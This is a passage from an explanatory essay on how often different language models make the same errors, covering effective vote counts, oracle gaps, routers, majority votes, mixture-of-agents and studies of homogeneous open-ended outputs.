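Adding more models like these would help little. As the panel grows, the number of effective votes (n_eff) approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here, and five of the nine models already provide 1.96 on average. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, Qwen3-32B. On two similar datasets, n_eff was 2.35 and 2.48, and the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

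Rewording the prompt or adding randomness to the answers barely changed n_eff. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Kohli attributes the drop to shared reasoning that amplifies shared errors, but the calculation uses only the final labels, so it can't show whether the models reasoned alike.

Pairs also vary widely around the average. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, φ was only 0.161, which makes the two models equivalent to 1.72 independent votes. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 0.603, equivalent to 1.25 votes. The n_eff figure measures how well a panel votes, so a panel with a low n_eff may still contain one member with the right answer.

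### Are some questions just hard?

Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts correlated errors whenever some questions are harder than others. Kohli tested whether this could explain the observed correlation, using disagreement among the 100 people as a measure of difficulty. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by disagreement, then shuffled each model's errors within each group. This kept each model's error rate in every group but removed any link between the models' errors on particular items. Over 10,000 shuffles, the average φ was 0.060, far below the observed 0.391.

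Another test simulated a panel whose members vote independently, each keeping its real error pattern at each level of difficulty. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real panel. Shared difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of this gap when items were split into three difficulty groups, and 13.5% when they were split into ten.

These tests account only for difficulty that makes people disagree. If people find an item easy but every model gets it wrong, the shuffling test counts the overlap as unexplained, even though the item is hard for models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) instead estimates each question's difficulty from the models' answers. It finds that accounting for difficulty reduces the excess correlation between models in data from HELM and HuggingFace. The two results are compatible because the methods measure difficulty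 differently.

Calling a question difficult doesn't explain why models miss it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) analyses the errors of a panel of model judges and attributes the largest shared pattern, which accounts for 29.2% of the variation, mainly to item difficulty, because the pattern correlates at 0.99 with the number of judges who err on an item. But any pattern that most of the judges share would correlate strongly with that number, whatever its cause. If a shared frame makes a question difficult, adjusting for difficulty removes the frame's effect along with any other shared cause of error.

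### Do people's errors overlap less?

Kohli's n_eff of 5.79 for people on the same 1,000 items isn't directly comparable with the much lower figure for models. For each item, the calculation drew ten labels at random from the 100 that people had given, so each simulated person combined labels from many annotators. This would hide any habit that a real person carries from one item to the next, whereas each model kept its habits across all 1,000 items. The human figure also uses ten labels per item rather than nine. With nine, the same formula would give about 5.5.

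The answer key also favours people, because it is their most popular label. With three labels, the most popular one always gets more than a third of the votes, so at most about two thirds of people can be wrong on any item, whereas all nine models were wrong on 51 items. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading counts as the right answer. A fair comparison would need real people who each label all the items, and a key that comes from neither the people nor the models.

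The answer key could also inflate the models' correlation on items where people were split, since a model that sides with a large minority counts as wrong. But this doesn't explain most of the correlation, because the models' n_eff was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

### Estimates that miss in the same direction

Fermi problems ask for rough estimates of quantities, such as the number of lift journeys in New York each day, so they give models many more ways to differ than multiple-choice questions do. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers to 529 such problems from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate 100 times too high has an error of +2.

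Asking one model the same question repeatedly helped very little. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, and averaging thirty answers reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7%. Errors in single answers from two different models were less correlated, at 0.591. By the formula for effective sample size (n_eff), thirty answers from one model are equivalent to 1.10 independent answers, and one answer from each of thirty models that differ as much as these do is equivalent to 1.65.

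Averaging each model's errors on each question, to remove the randomness of single answers, gives a correlation of 0.827 between models. A few extreme questions inflate that figure, because the true answers range from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰ and every model can be very wrong at either end. Methods that limit the influence of extremes give 0.64 to 0.67. All the models also tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. With that trend removed, the correlation is between 0.60 and 0.69, depending on the method.

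A shared wrong approach could produce these correlations. For example, if every model counts the morning journeys but omits the journeys back down, every estimate will be too low. But Fortuna and Bertalanič stress that the cause can't be inferred from the correlations. The models may have learned the same false facts from similar text, or the questions and answer key may be at fault. The researchers flagged 29 questions on which the models agreed with one another but not with the key. They could independently check the answers to four of these, and the models were right each time. Removing all 29 reduced the models' average shared error by only 5.3%, so a bad key is not the main cause.

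The prompts also make it hard to infer how a model approached a question. They required the number before the reasoning, and extended reasoning was switched off. A model could not write out a method before answering, so the errors may reflect quick impressions of size more than faulty methods.

In a further experiment, five of the models listed the factors in their estimate and a calculator multiplied them. The average error grew by about half a power of ten, which suggests that poor arithmetic was not the main problem. The factors themselves were often wrong, which could mean that a model left one out (a framing error) or gave the right factor a bad value (a gap in knowledge). In another experiment, each model in a mixed team was prompted to use a different method, such as starting from a known quantity or setting upper and lower bounds. The team's error fell by 4.6%, but the improvement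 was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing six kinds of prompt.

A team of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average of five teams that each used copies of one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team made only of copies of the most accurate model.

### Forecasts that share their luck

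*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors, measured as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models act as a single forecaster with some noise.

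But the errors of ideal forecasters would also correlate, because they all forecast the same unpredictable outcomes. Suppose every event has a 50% chance of happening, and two perfect forecasters say 50% each time. Both have an error of −0.5 when the event happens and +0.5 when it doesn't, so their errors correlate perfectly even though neither has made a mistake.

Now suppose each forecaster privately tosses a coin to decide whether to say 30% or 70%. The shared outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each forecaster's error, and the private coin contributes 0.2², or 0.04. The correlation between their errors is therefore 0.25 ÷ 0.29, or 0.86. That is higher than the figure for the three models, even though the mistakes the forecasters' coins introduce are independent.

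The site's human crowd gives a rough idea of how much of the models' error was unavoidable. The crowd's average squared error was 0.084, and the three models averaged 0.175. With a correlation of 0.77, about 0.135 of that 0.175 is shared by a pair of models. If no one could have forecast better than the crowd, 0.084 of the shared error was unavoidable. Subtracting it from both the shared and total error leaves 0.051 out of 0.091, a correlation of about 0.56. This is only a guide, since the crowd may have had more recent news than the models, and the models may have learned some of the outcomes in training.

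All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake. Good forecasters would not be that far off in one direction over 568 questions.

The same objection applies to a third dataset from Kim, Garg and colleagues, in which 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions. Each model's error is its rating minus a person's, so one odd human rating counts as an error for every model.

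### Is another company's model a different model?

Developers who want different errors often choose a model from another company. The clearest support for this practice is *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026), which compares 17 models that answer questions about images. On the main test of 20,001 questions, errors correlated at 0.67 on average between models in the same family and 0.53 between models in different families.

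However, some of those families contain near-copies. Five of the 17 models belong to the Qwen2.5-VL family, which accounts for 10 of the 15 within-family pairs. Three of these five are versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model with different extra training. The two Molmo entries are one model with two different prompts. By the n_eff formula, two models from the same family, with a correlation of 0.67, are worth 1.20 votes. Two from different families, with a correlation of 0.53, are worth 1.31, a gain of about a tenth of a vote.

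Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, found the opposite pattern. They gave models 300 claims, each with a fixed set of evidence, and asked for a verdict. Their measure, *error consistency*, is the one that Goel and colleagues' measure extends. It takes the share of claims on which two models are both right or both wrong, and compares it with the share that their accuracies alone would predict:

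error consistency = (observed share − expected share) ÷ (1 − expected share)

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be right or both to be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). An observed share of 82% gives an error consistency of 0, and a share of 91% gives 0.5.

Error consistency was 0.78 between Qwen 3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, and 0.52 between Qwen 27B and the smaller Qwen 9B. Qwen 27B and Gemma gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims they both got wrong. The table lists these figures with those from the other studies. The measures differ, so the numbers are comparable only within each row.

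| Study | Measure | Same family | Different families |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bugaud | Correlation of scores | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Kohli | φ | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Correlation of average errors | 0.833 | 0.825 |
| Pavlíček and colleagues | Error consistency | 0.52 (Qwen 9B and 27B) | 0.78 (Qwen 27B and Gemma) |

The fact-checking row compares single pairs, and Kohli's panel had only two same-family pairs, so neither gives a reliable estimate of the effect of family. Still, both show that exceptions are easy to find. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. Using only the best model from each of the seven families gave an n_eff of 1.93, slightly lower than the average of 2.09 for groups of seven drawn from the nine judges. The Fermi study found no clear family effect, though models of the same generation made more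 similar errors than other models (0.871 against 0.824).

The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that they make different errors. A developer can get better evidence by running the candidate models on questions with known answers and measuring how much their errors overlap. In Kohli's data, the estimate of n_eff settled after 200 to 300 items.

### From shared mistakes to shared frames

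Even an accurate measure of how often two models miss the same questions can't show whether they make the same framing errors. Suppose one model misses 300 questions and a second model also misses 174 of those. If 30 of the first model's misses are framing errors, the second model could share all 30 or none of them, and the overlap would still be 174.

Models with the same frame don't always fail together. Knight and Leveson's four programs shared a false assumption about angles but rarely failed together. Models with different frames can also give the same wrong answer. For the slow lift, one model might choose a new motor to shorten the wait, and another might choose it to raise the building's value.

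Multiple-choice tests also list the right answer, so a model can't leave it out of the candidates, though it can still misread the question or judge the options by the wrong standard.

When models make the same mistake, it is stronger evidence that they share a frame if the wrong answer follows from one particular frame. Models from three companies gave such an answer, 3/4, to the altered ant puzzle. They would have been unlikely to arrive at the same fraction through unrelated slips.

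Models' explanations can also show a shared standard that a count of errors would miss. One claim in the fact-checking study was that two named men had received eight-month sentences for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentences but didn't name the men. Qwen 27B answered that there was not enough information because nothing linked those names to the event, and Gemma gave the same verdict. Qwen 9B also noted the missing names but treated them as a minor gap and accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had. The prompt had asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the stricter verdict is easy to defend, but the answer key counts it as an error. A user checking Qwen 27B's verdict would have found disagreement from the smaller Qwen model but not from Gemma, a model of similar size from another company.

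## How much can be gained by choosing among several models' answers?

A user who sees two models disagree can read both replies and pick one, or leave the choice to a router or a majority vote. Each method returns an answer that some model has given, so none can help with a question that every model gets wrong.

### The ceiling

An *oracle* is a hypothetical selector that picks a correct answer whenever any model in the pool gave one. Even an oracle fails on the questions that every model gets wrong. The co-failure rate β is the share of such questions, so a method that returns one model's answer can be right on at most 1 − β of all questions.

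β measures how often a whole pool fails to propose the right answer. It isn't a rate of shared framing errors, because it also counts slips and missing knowledge.

The *oracle gap* is the oracle's accuracy minus that of the best single model. If the best model is wrong on a share e of the questions, the gap is (1 − β) − (1 − e), or e − β. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured it for the same 15 models on two sets of questions. One was a fairly easy mix of arithmetic, general knowledge, science and mathematics, and the other came from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test.

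| Questions | Best single model | Oracle | β | Oracle gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easier mix (480) | 0.923 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 0.967 | 0.033 | 0.044 |
| MMLU-Pro (200) | 0.850 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 0.970 | 0.030 | 0.120 |

All the models failed on the same question about equally often in both sets, yet the gap is nearly three times as large on MMLU-Pro because the best model there misses more questions that other models answer correctly. A low β means the ceiling is high, but there is little to gain if the best model is already close to it.

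### Three pools that look alike in pairs

Developers would find it convenient to calculate β from the pairwise error correlation φ, which many of them already measure. With three or more models, they can't. Chen proves this with a small construction. Take three models, A, B and C, that are each wrong on half the questions, and arrange their errors in three ways:

| Who is wrong | β | Oracle | Majority vote |
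| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody on a quarter of the questions, and A and B, A and C, or B and C on a quarter each | 0 | 100% | 25% |
| Each model independently, as if by tossing a coin | 1/8 | 87.5% | 50% |
| All three on a quarter of the questions, and A alone, B alone or C alone on a quarter each | 1/4 | 75% | 75% |

In the first arrangement, each model is wrong on two of the four quarters, and any two are both wrong on exactly one quarter. In the third, each model is wrong on the shared quarter and on one of its own, so any two are both wrong only on the shared quarter. Any two independent models are also both wrong on 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter, of the questions. So φ is 0 for every pair in all three pools, and by the n_eff formula each pool is worth three independent votes. Yet all three models are wrong together on none of the questions in the first arrangement, an eighth when the models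 are independent, and a quarter in the third arrangement.

The last column assumes that models that get the same question wrong give the same wrong answer. Then the pool with the highest ceiling does worst in a vote, because two wrong models outvote the one correct model on three quarters of the questions. The first pool is better for a developer with a good selector, and the third is better for one who can only count votes.

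### Sixty-seven models

Chen also tested a much larger pool of 67 models from 21 developers, ranging from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small open models. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems without answer options, every model missed the same 17 of 330 questions, giving a β of 0.052 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.081). The best single model got 83.6% right, and the oracle would have got 94.8%.

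Chen used a statistical model called a Gaussian copula to test whether pairwise correlations would have predicted this. The copula gives each language model a hidden score on every question, drawn from a bell curve, and treats the answer as wrong if the score falls below a cut-off. Chen set the correlation between each pair of models' scores to match how often that pair failed together. This predicted a β of 0.023, less than half the observed figure. A simpler version, which used one average correlation for all pairs, was right for pools of two but increasingly too low as the pool grew.

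The observed β exceeds the prediction by about ten questions out of 330. Chen attributes this to a few questions that every model gets wrong, which correlations between pairs can't represent. But the excess could also come from about ten questions where the answer key was wrong or the grading program didn't recognise the form of a correct answer. Chen reports no check of the key. The pool also left out pure reasoning models, which might have solved some of the 17 questions.

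A faulty answer key is less likely to explain the programming results. Chen kept only 63 competition problems for which a known correct solution passed the tests, so each problem had at least one right answer. All eighteen models failed the same five problems, compared with about three predicted from the pairs of models, though five is a very small number.

### The same questions without the options

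GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. When 52 models answered 130 of them in multiple-choice format, they never all missed the same question. Chen then removed the options and had 18 models write their own answers. All 18 were wrong on 10 of the 79 questions that had a complete set of graded answers, giving a β of 0.127 (interval 0.062 to 0.220).

The format made a difference, even though the two pools are not the same and 52 models have more chances than 18 to include a right answer. Eleven models answered in both formats. With the options, the best of them got 91% right, so at most 9% of the questions were missed by all 11. Without the options, at least 12.7% were missed by all 11.

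The options may have been supplying a candidate that no model would have proposed. If so, the ten questions are rare examples of models failing to propose a candidate rather than failing to recognise one. This inference is weak, because other explanations also fit.

Guessing could explain much of the change. If 18 models each picked one of four options at random, they would all miss a given question only 0.6% of the time. The multiple-choice results could therefore look almost the same if no model recognised the right answer to those ten questions and a few picked it by luck.

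β also depends on the grading rule. Five language models judged the written answers, and the majority decided. β would have been 0.241 (19 questions) if a correct mark had required all five judges to agree, and 0.038 (3 questions) if it had required only one judge's approval. Chen had no human experts check the verdicts, so nobody knows whether the additional answers accepted under the one-judge rule were correct.

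Errors in the answer key are another possible explanation, since Chen doesn't report auditing it for GPQA either. If the key is wrong, a model that works out the true answer is marked wrong in both formats, but a weaker model may still pick the keyed option by chance in multiple choice. Some questions may also have more than one defensible answer once the options are removed. A better test of proposing would add the correct answer to a list of the models' own wrong answers and check whether they chose it more often than chance.

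### What a router can find

The oracle gap on MMLU-Pro was 12 points, but an oracle knows the answer key. A router usually has only the question to go on. Chen trained and tested routers only on the easier mix, where there were 4.4 points to gain:

- A simple statistical router, which used the words in the question and its subject area, scored 0.906 on questions held back from its training, against 0.901 for the best single model. That is about 9% of the available gain, with an interval that includes zero.
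- A more elaborate version, which predicted each model's chance of success, did slightly worse than the best single model.
- A router trained to name the best model directly did much worse.
- GPT-5-mini, given each question and a short description of every model's strengths, sent all the questions to the best single model and so gained nothing.

These results don't show how much a router could gain on MMLU-Pro, where the models' scores leave more room for improvement. Larger comparisons are slightly more encouraging. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) covers 33 models and 21 datasets, and *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists its averages. The best single model scored 68.0, the best router 71.9 and the oracle 91.6, so the best router closed about a sixth of the gap between the best single model and the oracle. Choosing the best model for each dataset in hindsight would have scored 73.1. Most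 of the gap therefore comes from differences between questions within a dataset, which can't be predicted just by knowing each model's strong subjects.

*The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares 21 routing methods and finds that many reach similar accuracy, well below the oracle. More training data, larger text encoders and fuller training added only 1.24 points on average. The paper suggests that routers may need part of an attempted answer as input, because some difficulties appear only once a model starts working on the problem. This would presumably apply to the slow lift, since nothing in the tenants' complaint indicates that it should go to the model with knowledge about boredom.

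No router can capture the part of the gap that is due to luck. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting any question right. If it answers every question twice, at least one answer will be right 96% of the time, an oracle gap of 16 points. But neither run is better suited to any particular question, so a router has nothing to learn. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) tested for this in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, using five versions of one vision-language model that differed only in the random seed used in training. On one measure, the oracle gap was 0.113, and chance alone would have produced 0.096 of it. Chen measured the oracle gaps without repeating the runs, so some of those gains may also be luck.

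### Outvoting the right answer

A majority vote requires no prediction, but it discards a correct answer that only a few models give. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, and a vote among all 15 got 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

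At least one model was right on 300 questions, Gemini on 276 and the vote on about 257, so the vote lost about 43 questions that some model had answered correctly. On 22 questions, only one, two or three models were right. Those models might still have won the vote if the others had split among the three wrong options, but models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

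Manrique and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the models collectively "know" the answers but that no aggregation rule can recover them without labelled data. If fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time, so the models' score of 98.4% is no evidence of collective knowledge. The only aggregation rule they tried was a plain vote. A vote that gave more weight to better models might have done better, though a developer would need a way to identify those models without labelled data.

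The five questions that all 15 models missed differed in kind. According to the researchers, one required a document that the prompt didn't include, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a contested doctrine. In the other two, the right answer was an option such as "both" or "none of the above", and the models chose a more specific one. The "none" question, about the composition of Congress, is the closest to a framing error, because answering it correctly meant rejecting every specific candidate. But it is only one question, and the models may simply have lacked the facts about Congress.

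Votes among a few models often fail to beat the best member too. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) examines 31,900 groups of two to four models, drawn from a pool of 30, on MMLU-Pro. Every group had a positive oracle gap, but the vote beat the best member in only 10% of the groups of three. In Chen's test of all 455 possible groups of three from the 15-model pool, the vote averaged 10 points below the best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below on the easier mix. The main reason is that two weaker models can outvote a strong one.

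A vote is therefore likely to waste a model chosen for thinking differently, though no one has tested this on framing errors specifically.

### Several samples of one strong model

Since weaker members lower a group's performance, a developer might get better answers by asking the strongest model several times. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. In a *mixture-of-agents*, several models (the proposers) each answer a question, and another model (the aggregator) reads their answers and writes a final one. Their alternative, *Self-MoA*, samples all the proposed answers from one strong model.

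The first test used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge based on GPT-4 compares a system's replies with GPT-4's own. Given one answer from each of six models, the aggregator won 59.1% of comparisons. Given six answers from the best of those models, WizardLM-2-8x22B, it won 65.7%. WizardLM alone won 53.1%, and the other five models won between 25.4% and 43.9%, so the mixture had replaced five of WizardLM's answers with answers from weaker models. A win means only that the judge preferred the reply, which may not have been correct.

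The researchers then combined three small models, specialised in general knowledge, code and mathematics respectively, in more than 70 ways and measured how the results varied with the proposers' accuracy and diversity. An increase of one standard deviation in the proposers' average accuracy was associated with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points, depending on the test, while the same increase in the diversity of their answers was associated with a gain of 1.4 to 2.8 points. Diversity therefore helped when quality stayed the same, but quality mattered more, and adding different models often lowered quality.

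Self-MoA's lead also depended on knowing which model was best for the task. When questions from all three tests were combined and the developer had to pick a single model for all of them, Self-MoA practically tied with the best mixture, scoring 59.7% against 60.0%.

Mixing equally accurate models didn't necessarily help either. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B each got about 66% on the general-knowledge test. An aggregator scored 70.7% when it read three answers from each, 69.0% when it read six from Qwen, and 71.3% when it read six from Llama. Two models with the same score can evidently differ in how useful their answers are to an aggregator. All of these are 2024 models, most of them small, so the effects may differ in size for current models.

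Chen's comparison of newer models at matched quality slightly favoured mixing. It compared a mixed group of six models with similar accuracy on MMLU-Pro (74% to 86.5%) against repeated samples of the best single model. Errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between samples of one model. By the n_eff formula, three answers are worth 1.63 independent votes if they come from different models and 1.15 if they come from the same one. With three answers on each side, the mixed group was 2.7 points more accurate on average, and its lead ranged from 1 to 5 points over 60 ways of dividing up the samples. On MATH-500, where different models' errors were more correlated (0.59), the lead was 2 points and not statistically significant.

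Repeated samples can also be so similar that choosing among them gains little. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) reports that when Qwen3.6-35B answered each GPQA-Diamond question five times, all five answers were the same on 87.5% of the questions. An oracle choosing among the five would have gained only 3 points over taking the first answer. When a language model chose instead, it picked a correct answer in 5 of the 18 cases where the first answer was wrong and a later one was right, but it also replaced 15 of 283 correct first answers with wrong ones.

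A developer needs models that are accurate and make different errors. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) finds that teams chosen partly for low error overlap did better than teams chosen for accuracy alone, under all four combining methods tested.

### Answers that nobody gave

The ceiling of 1 − β applies only to methods that return one member's answer. An average can be right when every guess is wrong, as with the earlier guesses of 80, 90 and 130. Pooling many samples can have a similar effect. Suppose one model answers "motor" in 50% of samples, "mirrors" in 40% and "extra lift" in 10%, while another answers "extra lift" in 50%, "mirrors" in 40% and "motor" in 10%. Each model's most common answer is wrong, but the correct answer, "mirrors", is the most common in the combined samples. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) examines weighted pooling for pairs of models and finds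 that such cases contribute a negligible amount in practice.

An aggregator that writes its own answer can combine parts of several proposals or solve the problem afresh, rather than just pick one. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, Kim (2026) gave the same aggregator 200 questions with no other answers, with one model's answer, with three copies of that answer, and with answers from three different models. Kim ran the test with a weak panel and a strong one, and the strong panel's models also had more room to reason.

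| What the aggregator saw | Weak panel | Strong panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No other answers | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| One answer | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| The same answer three times | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| Three models' answers | 41.5% | 62.0% |

Seeing the strong panel's three answers raised the aggregator's accuracy by 15.5 points, but seeing just one strong answer raised it by 8.8. Three different answers were therefore worth 6.7 points more than one answer, and 3.3 points more than the same answer shown three times. The weak panel made the aggregator worse than it was on its own, so it didn't reliably ignore unhelpful answers.

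We can't tell from these totals whether the aggregator ever passed the ceiling. It could have gained all 15.5 points by adopting correct answers that a panel member had given. To find out, an experimenter would have to count the questions where every proposed answer was wrong but the final answer was right, then check how many of those the aggregator could solve alone.

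## Do differently trained models propose different ideas?

An oracle can pick mirrors only if some model has suggested them. Open-ended requests, such as "write a metaphor about time", have many acceptable answers, and each model must come up with its own. They therefore show more of what models would suggest than multiple-choice tests do.

### Eight models in the top fifty

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations to more than 70 models. The paper focuses on 25 of the models, each of which answered every request 50 times.

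The researchers compared the answers using an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists, and a score called cosine similarity measures how close two lists are, up to a maximum of 1. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request several times, its answers averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Asked to describe some iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

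Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers to each request, picked out the 50 most similar to one another, and counted how many models had written them. If every model had its own distinctive answer, all 50 would come from one model. On average, the 50 came from about eight models, which the researchers took as a sign that different models converge on the same content.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models. Eight is closer to one than to 22, and nobody knows what the count would be for 25 independent writers. Even a count of one wouldn't prove that the models had different ideas, because all 25 could compare time to a river while one of them filled all 50 places by using nearly the same sentence every time.

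### One river and many small streams

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a plot of metaphors for time, in which Jiang and colleagues saw two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They found that a two-dimensional plot like this captures only 25% to 41% of the variation in the answers, so they had a language model note what each answer compared time to. They did the same for answers from 43 of the original models.

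| Time compared to | 15 newer models (750 answers) | 43 original models (2,150 answers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The table leaves out other comparisons, including a sculptor, which appeared in 18.4% of the newer answers. Some answers contain more than one comparison. In both pools there is one very common idea and a long list of uncommon ones, rather than two clusters. (Another version of Jiang and colleagues' paper has more cautious wording, and speaks only of two visually prominent regions in the plot.)

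This correction doesn't make the models look more original, since answers are more concentrated when 90% share one idea than when they split evenly between two. But it matters to users, because if models already produce other ideas now and then, a different prompt or more samples may bring them out.

Most of the uncommon ideas, though, came from answers that listed several metaphors. In the newer pool, 132 answers did this, and five of the 15 models wrote most of them. Of the 37 things that the models compared time to, 26 appeared only in these lists. Of the 617 answers that used one metaphor, 85.1% used the river. So a user who wants more ideas may gain as much from a model that lists options as from a model with different training.

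"Time" was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a group of human writers might have done much the same.

### How similar are two different ideas?

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a similarity of 0.8 should not be judged against the 0.1 that unrelated answers score, because any two sensible replies to the same request will score above 0.1 by sharing a topic, a language and a style. As a stricter baseline, they propose the similarity between answers to the same request that use different ideas, such as a river and a thief.

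When a language model sorted the original models' answers by idea, pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20% of them scored above 0.8. When a clustering program sorted the same answers, the median was 0.72, and 32% scored above 0.8. A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea.

Part of the original finding holds up. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. This excess is better evidence that a model repeats itself than that different models agree. Average scores between different models range from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end of that range is about what pairs with different ideas score.

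The stricter comparison has a weakness too, because it uses only answers from models. If all the models write in a similar style, that style raises the score even when the ideas differ. Human answers would help settle this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but didn't use them because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

### People for comparison

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) took 390 prompts in 13 languages, with about three human answers to each, from a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They had 23 open models answer every prompt 50 times and measured similarity with the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues.

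| Source of the two answers | Average similarity |
| --- | --- |
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Asking a different model gave more variety than asking the same model again, but less than asking another person. Answers from two models were more alike than answers from two people in every language except Basque.

Answer length may explain part of the gap between models and people. The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the people's 585, and a long answer has room for all the standard points. Davey and colleagues found that length didn't explain the repetition within each model, but they didn't check this for pairs of different models.

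Low similarity isn't always a good sign, either, because incoherent text also scores as original on this measure. Only eight of the 253 pairs of models were less alike than two people, and all eight included one of two very small models whose text in languages other than English was often incoherent.

The study also can't show whether users should ask the same question in another language. Each language had its own prompts, so Davey and colleagues could not check whether a model's Japanese answer contained an idea that its English answer lacked.

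### Wording, claims and formulations

Embedding scores mix three kinds of variety. "Fit a stronger motor" and "upgrade the drive unit" differ in *wording*. "The motor is old" and "the doors close slowly" are different *claims*, but both treat the length of the wait as the problem. "The tenants are bored" is a different *formulation* of the problem and leads to remedies that the other two don't. Correcting framing errors requires variety in formulation.

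*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measured how varied 27 models' claims were on 155 topics, including people and events from 12 countries. The researchers used 200 different prompts for each topic. A language model broke the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and another program grouped those that meant the same thing. The researchers then calculated each model's *effective number* of claims, which is the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. For example, two claims with shares of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4.

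Newer releases make more varied claims than older ones in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5 scored highest among the models, with an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, but the top pages from a Google search scored 3,110 or more. This growth is compatible with the repetition that Schaeffer and colleagues found in recent models, because two answers can both begin with the river and then add different details.

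Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more, which narrows what they write. Invented facts could also contribute to the difference. The method counts claims without checking whether they are true, so a small model that makes things up would score as more varied.

These figures describe each model separately, so they don't show what a second model would add. If two models each make 2,000 equally common claims about a topic, together they might make anywhere from 2,000 to 4,000 distinct claims, depending on how much they overlap.

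One result suggests that many models share a gap. For eight countries, Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries and the local-language articles significantly more for none. The prompts were in English, which may account for some of this. Still, someone who asks several models about an event in one of these countries may miss information found only in local sources.

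Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring formulations. They measured how many of the valid answers to a question a model gives, counting ways of reasoning as well as facts. In one task, models had to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs, some of which approach the problem quite differently, but in ten attempts the models kept producing Euclid's.

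In the other task, models wrote about a well-known member of a profession, such as a physicist or a chemist. Different models tended to choose different people, so combining them added some names. But all ten models together mentioned only 2% to 24% of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia lists. Those lists are a demanding standard, since most people asked for a famous physicist would also say Einstein. Choosing Einstein or giving Euclid's proof isn't an error, either. The experiment shows how narrow the usual answers are, but not whether they ever leave out an answer that is needed.

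### Asking for something else

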